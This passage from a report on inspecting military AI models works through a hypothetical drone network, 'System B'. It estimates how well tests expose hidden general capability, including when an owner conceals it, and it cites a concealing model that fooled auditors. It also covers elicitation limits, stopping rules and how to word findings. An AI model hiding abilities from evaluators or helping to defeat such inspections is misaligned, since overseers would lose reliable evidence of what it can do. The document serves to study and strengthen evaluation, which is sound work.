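| Flagged by the boards alone | 20 | 2 |
| Flagged only after retraining | 17 | 2 |
| Never flagged | 3 | 36 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

Running the second test on the systems that passed the first avoids the common mistake of measuring the two tests separately and multiplying their miss rates. Multiplying assumes that the tests miss generalists independently, but heavy compression might help a model escape both.

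Together, the two tests expose 37 of the 40 generalists, so *q*₁ is 0.925. They also flag 4 of the 40 detectors, so *q*₀ is 0.1. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

(1 − 0.925)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.075/0.9 = 1/12

The owner then allows the same two tests on System B, and neither flags it. Inspectors divide their earlier odds that it is general by 12:

| Probability of "general" before the inspection | Odds before | Odds after | Probability after |
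|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 1 to 48 | 2% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 12 | 7.7% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

Two governments can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about System B, but they can agree on the factor of 12 and publish it separately from their suspicions. That factor is an estimate from a small sample. The tests missed 3 of 40 generalists, but the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 18 percent, which would reduce the factor to about 5.

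The calculation so far assumes that System B's owner has not hidden its ability. Suppose instead that, if System B is general, there is a 10 percent chance that the owner has concealed this perfectly, for example by diverting every board to an ordinary detector. When concealment is perfect, inspectors will get a clean result exactly as often as they would from a narrow system.

If *c* is the chance of perfect concealment in a general system, the likelihood ratio after *n* clean inspections becomes

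*c* + (1 − *c*) × [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

After one inspection it is 0.1 + 0.9/12, or 0.175, so the clean result divides the odds by 5.7 instead of 12. The second term shrinks with every further inspection, but the first stays at 0.1, so even an endless series of clean inspections can divide the odds by at most ten.

For a government that started at even odds, the probability that System B is general changes as follows:

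| Clean inspections | No concealment | 10 percent chance of perfect concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 9.1% |
| Any larger number | approaches 0% | stays at 9.1% |

The figures in the middle column are optimistic because they depend on the inspections being independent, and a second team would probably miss some of the same generalists as the first.

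Under Kaur's decision rule, if a false clearance would be 20 times as bad for a state as a false alarm, the state should clear System B only when the odds that it is general are 1 to 20 or lower. With even starting odds and a 10 percent chance of perfect concealment, no number of clean inspections can bring the odds below 1 to 10, so the state could not clear the system. If better safeguards against swapped systems reduced the chance of concealment to 1 percent, two clean inspections would bring the odds to about 1 to 59, which is low enough to clear it.

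Nobody knows the right value of *c*. A concealing model fooled the blue team in AISI's auditing game, which is a reason not to set *c* at zero, but one game isn't enough to estimate it. Inspectors can still report the highest value of *c* at which they would clear the system and let each government judge whether the true value is lower.

An owner who conceals too thoroughly can make a long clean record look suspicious. The inspectors' procedure flags a genuine detector 10 percent of the time, so if these false alarms occur independently, a genuine detector has only a 35 percent chance of getting through ten inspections without one. Suppose a concealing owner makes sure that its system never raises an alarm of any kind. For a government that started at even odds, the probability that System B is general falls to 11.5 percent after two clean inspections, then rises to 22 percent after ten.

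In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues found the same pattern in police lineups. They assumed that the suspect was as likely to be guilty as innocent before any witness came forward, and that one lineup in 100 was so biased that nearly every witness would pick the suspect. Under those assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses could establish guilt with 95 percent certainty. Beyond a certain point, a biased lineup explained further agreement better than a guilty suspect did.

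Engineers who certify safety-critical software have a related problem, because a long run without faults may mean that the test runs were too alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if assessors have too little confidence in a system at the start and doubt that the runs are independent, a long enough series of perfect results will lower their confidence. Salako and Zhao call such testing futile and calculate how much initial confidence is needed to avoid it, so assessors can check before they start testing.

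## How much probing is enough

Inspectors can always try one more wording, task family or retraining run on System B, but at some point they have to stop and report, and the owner will want to know in advance when. People who test civilian models for dangerous abilities disagree about how much effort is enough. Some think no amount of testing can show that an ability is absent. Others would stop once testers have tried as hard as anyone who might misuse the model would, or once they have left a safe margin for the improvements they forecast in methods. Inspectors could also compare the cost of adding an ability to the system with the cost of getting a general model elsewhere.

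### The view that no amount is enough

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that passing a test proves a model has an ability, but failures never establish an upper limit on what it can do. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out a model's best performance, because further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might reveal an ability they missed.

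On CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of the software flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A model can also pick up missing skills from the material it is working on, so one that narrowly fails every part of a job might still complete the whole job.

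OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets new AI laws, treats the result of any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because methods keep improving. But it also says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability. The two statements are compatible if a test can fairly estimate what a model can do with known methods, but not with methods that nobody has invented yet.

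The Naptime result also concerns skill at a hard job, in a model whose general capability was not in doubt. An inspector of System B wants to know whether the network can read a sign, an ability that should take much less effort to elicit. Failed probes also lower the odds that a system is general when inspectors know how often their procedure detects general capability in systems known to have it.

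Barnett and Thiergart could reply that those detection rates have the same limitation, since a method nobody has thought of is missing from both the trials on known generalists and the inspection. That is a good reason never to report that a network "cannot read," but inspectors can still report a finding with its date and the methods they used.

### Matching whoever might exploit the ability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, sets a more practical goal. Its tests are meant to approximate everything a likely adversary could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, because an adversary could.

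According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI used its most effective internal reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, as capable as possible in dangerous areas. It did this to estimate what the most sophisticated actors could achieve.

Testers who follow this standard have to guess how good the adversary is. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are classified. The adversary can also keep working after the test ends. OpenAI's policy is to watch for new methods and reassess its tests as needed. The details may soon change, because the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

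The standard suits a company that worries about outsiders exploiting a hidden ability, because the company has better access to the model than they do. In a military inspection, the system's owner is the party most likely to exploit such an ability, and the owner has better access than the inspectors.

| | Company testing for misuse by outsiders | Inspectors testing System B |
|---|---|---|
| Who might exploit the ability | A customer or a criminal | The owner |
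| What the testers can use | The weights, fine-tuning and a version without refusals | Whatever the owner allows |
| What the exploiter can use | Usually a monitored service | The weights, the training records and the contractor's engineers |
| Who has more time | Outsiders, but with weaker access | The owner, with better access |

Four inspectors working for 20 days would put in 80 person-days. If the owner assigned ten engineers to the system for the six months between inspections, they would put in about 1,250 person-days, or about 16 times as much. The engineers' advantage is even larger than that, because they know how the contractor compressed the network and the inspectors have to guess.

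Visiting inspectors therefore cannot match the owner's effort, but the parties can limit how much effort the inspectors need to match. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends comparing what novices, experts, organizations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. Inspectors could similarly report what a small team could get from System B in a week, and make no claim about what a national program could achieve in a year. A certificate that expires sooner also requires less probing, because it only has to cover what the owner could do before the next visit.

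### Forecasting later methods and adding a margin

Apollo Research uses the term "evals gap" for the difference between the tests that safety decisions require and the tests that exist. In the debate over whether testers can close it, some researchers gave up on strict guarantees and proposed forecasts instead. Testers would measure how a model's performance rises with the money and work spent on eliciting it, then predict what 10, 100 or 1,000 times as much would achieve, allowing for better methods. If the upper end of the forecast crossed an agreed level, they would treat the model as having the ability.

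Suppose inspectors attach a new output layer to System B and train it on more and more boards. The numbers here are invented. The score is 1 percentage point above guessing after 10 boards, 3 points after 100 and 5 points after 1,000, so each tenfold increase adds 2 points. The inspectors also extend the same kind of trend for 40 reference systems and compare the forecasts with the true scores. For 38 of the systems, the true score is at most 2 points above the forecast after one more tenfold increase, and at most 4 points above it after two. The inspectors use these 2 and 4 points as the margins for System B's forecasts.

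| Boards the owner might use | Forecast above guessing | Margin | Upper end | Within a limit of 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 points | 2 points | 9 points | Yes |
| 100,000 | 9 points | 4 points | 13 points | No |

The inspectors could clear System B against an owner who uses 10,000 boards but not against one who uses 100,000, so the forecast would mean little unless it stated how many boards it assumed.

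Forecasts fail when ability jumps, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a better elicitation method can cause such a jump. They add that forecasters have no track record to justify trusting them. System B is at risk because gains from fine-tuning tend to follow an S-shaped curve, which looks almost flat at first. Supporters of forecasting reply that people can check its accuracy. If reference systems often jump, inspectors will see large errors and should either widen the margin or give up the forecast.

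A margin also needs a limit to apply to, and companies have been slow to set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. For System B, the parties would have to agree on the 10-point limit before anyone made a forecast.

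### Comparing with the cost of a general model

Inspectors could also stop once they have shown that adding a general ability to System B would cost its owner about as much as getting a general model elsewhere. This standard is an inference from several sources, none of which proposes it. Barnett and Thiergart observe that well-resourced actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to draw an ability out of an AI system, at least while the system is no better than people. CSIS wants testers to measure how much risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. OpenAI tracks only dangers that people could not bring about without advanced AI.

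Suppose three engineers would need four months (12 engineer-months) to fit a public vision-language model to the drone's computer. If two weeks of retraining would make System B read, its network gives the owner a large head start and inspectors should not clear it. If making System A read would also take 12 engineer-months, its network gives the owner no advantage over starting with the public model. Inspectors therefore need not try any method that would take the owner more than 12 engineer-months.

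Public models are free to download and keep getting easier to fit to small computers, which makes this test easier to pass. If fitting one takes only a week, System B passes too, even though its network can almost read already. A drone that openly carried a general model would also pass.

Counting the time a change takes and the risk of discovery partly answers this objection. An owner might switch on a hidden ability in 200 drones overnight, whereas replacing the network in all of them takes an update that inspectors could notice. But if a replacement would be just as quick and hard to detect, a ban on general models in these drones restricts very little, however well inspectors test. The parties would then do better to limit the drones' computers or data links.

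### Yardsticks already in use

The most detailed official standard is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most capable civilian models. Companies that sign it must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, which the code defines as going beyond best practice. The methods must minimize the risk that testers miss an ability or that the model deceives them. The table shows how the main provisions would carry over to System B.

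| What the code asks for | What it would mean for System B |
|---|---|
| Match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model | Match the owner, which visiting inspectors cannot do |
| Match the expected use, including scaffolds and tools | Test with the drone's own data links and any planned additions |
| Allow enough time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods | About 19,200 photographs, at 30 seconds each and eight hours a day |
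| Give suitable access to internal signals, raw outputs and the version with the fewest safeguards | Let inspectors read the signals before the box-drawing stage |
| Provide computing time and engineers to fix bugs and refusals | Lend staff who can bypass the camera software |

Twenty days is a sensible minimum for System B. Testing 50 task families with 299 trials each would take about 16 working days, which leaves four for fixing faults. Setting a separate limit for each family, with all 50 limits holding at once, would take about 37 days.

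The code also lets a company skip some of the work if its model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on simple benchmarks and nothing else suggests greater risk. Inspectors should not copy this shortcut, though it is reasonable for a company that built both models and knows how they differ. A general model disguised as a vehicle detector would also score low, so an owner could use the shortcut to get the model past inspectors.

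The code now has some legal force, though neither it nor the EU's AI Act applies to purely military systems. OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) describes the code as a co-regulatory instrument that turns the Act's duties into specific measures. Signing it is one way to show compliance with the Act. On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation. It can also fine their providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

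"State of the art" is also hard to measure. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' elicitation with the code's requirements, based on reported practices such as flexible token limits in hacking tests. These practices show which kinds of methods a company tried but not how well it used them, so inspectors also need detection rates from reference systems.

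### Who has to prove what

If testing leaves doubt, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) place it on the developer. They want regulators to make companies publish and justify each assumption behind their tests, and to have outside experts review the list and its justifications. They argue that development should stop if the justifications are inadequate.

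They name three assumptions for existing models, and all three apply to System B:

- The testers have thought of every harmful use that matters. Here, the twelve task families would have to cover whatever the rival state fears.
- A system that fails the test tasks cannot do the real ones. The box-only output makes this doubtful for System B.
- The testers have drawn out the system's ability. Without retraining, inspectors could hardly claim this.

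OpenAI has applied a similar presumption to its own work. On August 7, 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After more tests, OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra did meet the critical threshold (*Path to Astra*). The presumption was right in this case, but one case doesn't show how often it would wrongly restrict a harmless model. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

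It is fairer to make each side prove what it controls than to put the whole burden on the military owner. The owner has the most control over the evidence, so it would have to provide access and show that the test unit matches the fielded drones. But the owner of System A cannot prove that its detector lacks every possible hidden ability, and a rule that demands this would condemn honest owners. The inspectors would have to list their assumptions and show that their procedure exposes most known generalists. If the owner refuses access, the inspectors should withhold clearance without accusing the owner of cheating.

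### A rule for stopping

When to stop probing depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If testers wrongly clear a system, the rival state plans around a limit that does not exist. A false alarm may force an honest owner to withdraw a useful system, and could persuade other owners to refuse inspections.

Another inspection is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a false clearance costs a government $200 million and a false alarm $10 million. As in the earlier example, it should then clear System B only at odds of 1 to 20 or lower. With the same detection rates, even starting odds and a 1 percent chance of perfect concealment, the expected losses are as follows:

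| Inspections so far | Best decision now | Expected loss now | Expected loss after one more inspection | Most that the next one is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuse clearance | $5.0 million | $5.0 million | Nothing by itself |
| One, clean | Refuse clearance | $9.2 million | $3.7 million | $5.5 million |
| Two, both clean | Clear | $3.3 million | $2.9 million | $0.5 million |

After one clean inspection, the probability that System B is general is 8.5 percent. The expected loss from clearing it is about $17 million (8.5 percent of $200 million), compared with about $9.2 million from refusing it (91.5 percent of $10 million), so the government should still refuse. A second inspection is valuable because a clean result would change that decision. A third is worth at most $500,000, and the government should skip it if it costs more.

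The first row shows why inspectors need to plan ahead. One clean result is not enough for clearance, so the first inspection has no value unless a second may follow. A government that considered a false clearance only five times as bad as a false alarm would clear the system after one clean result.

The calculation assumes independent inspections, and nobody can put an exact price on a false clearance. But it makes the parties argue about costs before they know the results. They could then agree on this rule:

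1. Before testing, check whether clearance is possible at all. At even starting odds and a cost ratio of 20 to 1, it is impossible if the chance of perfect concealment is 5 percent or more, and the inspectors should ask for better safeguards instead of more boards.
2. Fix the task families, methods, budget and marks for success, along with the longest time the testing may take.
3. Stop and report breadth when the system has succeeded in the agreed number of unrelated families and repeated its success on new items.
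4. Stop and report that no breadth was found when the inspectors have completed every agreed method and the next inspection would cost more than it is worth.
5. Stop and report an inconclusive result if time runs out, if the owner refuses a method that the claim requires, or if the procedure turns out to miss too many known generalists.

Governments with different suspicions may decide differently under the fourth step. The inspectors can still apply all the agreed methods once and let each government decide whether to pay for another visit.

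### When a finding expires

Inspectors should state in advance what would lead them to reopen their finding. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already do something similar by naming the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. They must update their report after further training, new tools, more computing time per task, a serious incident or a major improvement in test methods. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when their abilities have not changed.

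OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is looser about small changes. If an earlier model stayed below a threshold for dangerous capability, a compressed or fine-tuned copy ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a large gain. Inspectors could accept this rule for compression, which is unlikely to give a narrow detector new skills, but they should not accept it for fine-tuning, which can add them.

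For System B, the list of events might look like this:

| Event | Why it matters | What inspectors should do |
|---|---|---|
| An update changes the weights | The new network may have abilities that the old one lacked | Test it on new boards before the owner fields it |
| The drone gets a more powerful computer | A larger general model would now fit | Check which network the owner installed, and test it if it is new |
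| The owner adds a text display or data link | The network can now express abilities that the boxes hid | Test the fielded system again |
| Researchers find a new elicitation method | The earlier failures may have come from weak methods | Try it on the reference systems first |
| A drone behaves oddly or an insider comes forward | The system may have an undeclared ability | Test for that ability |
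| Six months pass | The owner may have made changes that nobody reported | Compare a new random sample of drones with the sealed one |

New elicitation methods appear constantly, and an owner could fairly object if inspectors reopened the case for each one. Inspectors can avoid this by first trying new methods on reference systems. If the old procedure missed three of 40 known generalists and the new method exposes two of those three, inspectors have a good reason to retest System B. If it exposes none, they can leave the finding in place. Stelling and colleagues similarly point out that a company may have to update its safeguards when scaffolds improve, even if its model stays the same.

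A finding that a system has broad capabilities does not expire in the same way, because later failures cannot undo it. It should stand until the owner replaces the network and asks for a new inspection.

### Wording three findings on System B

A government will probably quote one sentence from the inspectors' report and ignore the rest, so the main sentence has to state the limits of its claim. The dates and results below are invented.

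If inspectors find breadth, they can state it firmly. They should still avoid guessing how much more the network can do or whether the owner knew about it:

> Between March 1 and March 26, System B's network showed competence in three unrelated task families outside its declared purpose. It marked the correct vehicle on 24 of 25 boards in reading, 23 of 25 in arithmetic and 22 of 25 in general knowledge, where guessing would give 12 or 13. It repeated these results on new boards. We found no person or outside computer supplying the answers. The results contradict the owner's declaration, but they do not show the upper limit of the network's abilities or that the owner knew about them.

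A clean result needs more detail, because it is only as good as the search behind it. The inspectors also should not claim that the network's true score is within 10 points of guessing in every family, since 25 boards per family are too few to show that:

> **We found no breadth at the stated effort.** Between March 1 and March 26, we tested the network on twelve task families outside its declared purpose and found no competence in any of them. For each family, we used 25 new boards and trained a new output layer on 100 examples. The same procedure correctly identified 37 of 40 known generalists and wrongly flagged 4 of 40 known detectors as general. If the owner did not conceal the network's ability, this result lowers the odds that the network is general by a factor of about 12. We did not test longer retraining. This finding expires on September 26, or earlier if one of the listed events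 occurs.

If the owner had allowed only the three-day visit, the same low scores would mean much less. In the invented trial on reference systems, the boards alone exposed only half of the known generalists. A clean result would therefore divide the odds by only 1.9, and the inspectors should not let the owner present it as a clearance:

> Our tests of System B between March 1 and March 3 were **inconclusive**, neither confirming nor contradicting the owner's declaration. System B's choice of boxes showed no clear sign of competence in twelve task families outside its declared purpose, but tests on the same boards missed half of the known generalists we tested. To reach a finding, we would need to train a new output layer on 100 examples per family, but the owner did not allow retraining. Until we reach a finding, neither side should describe System B as cleared or as general.
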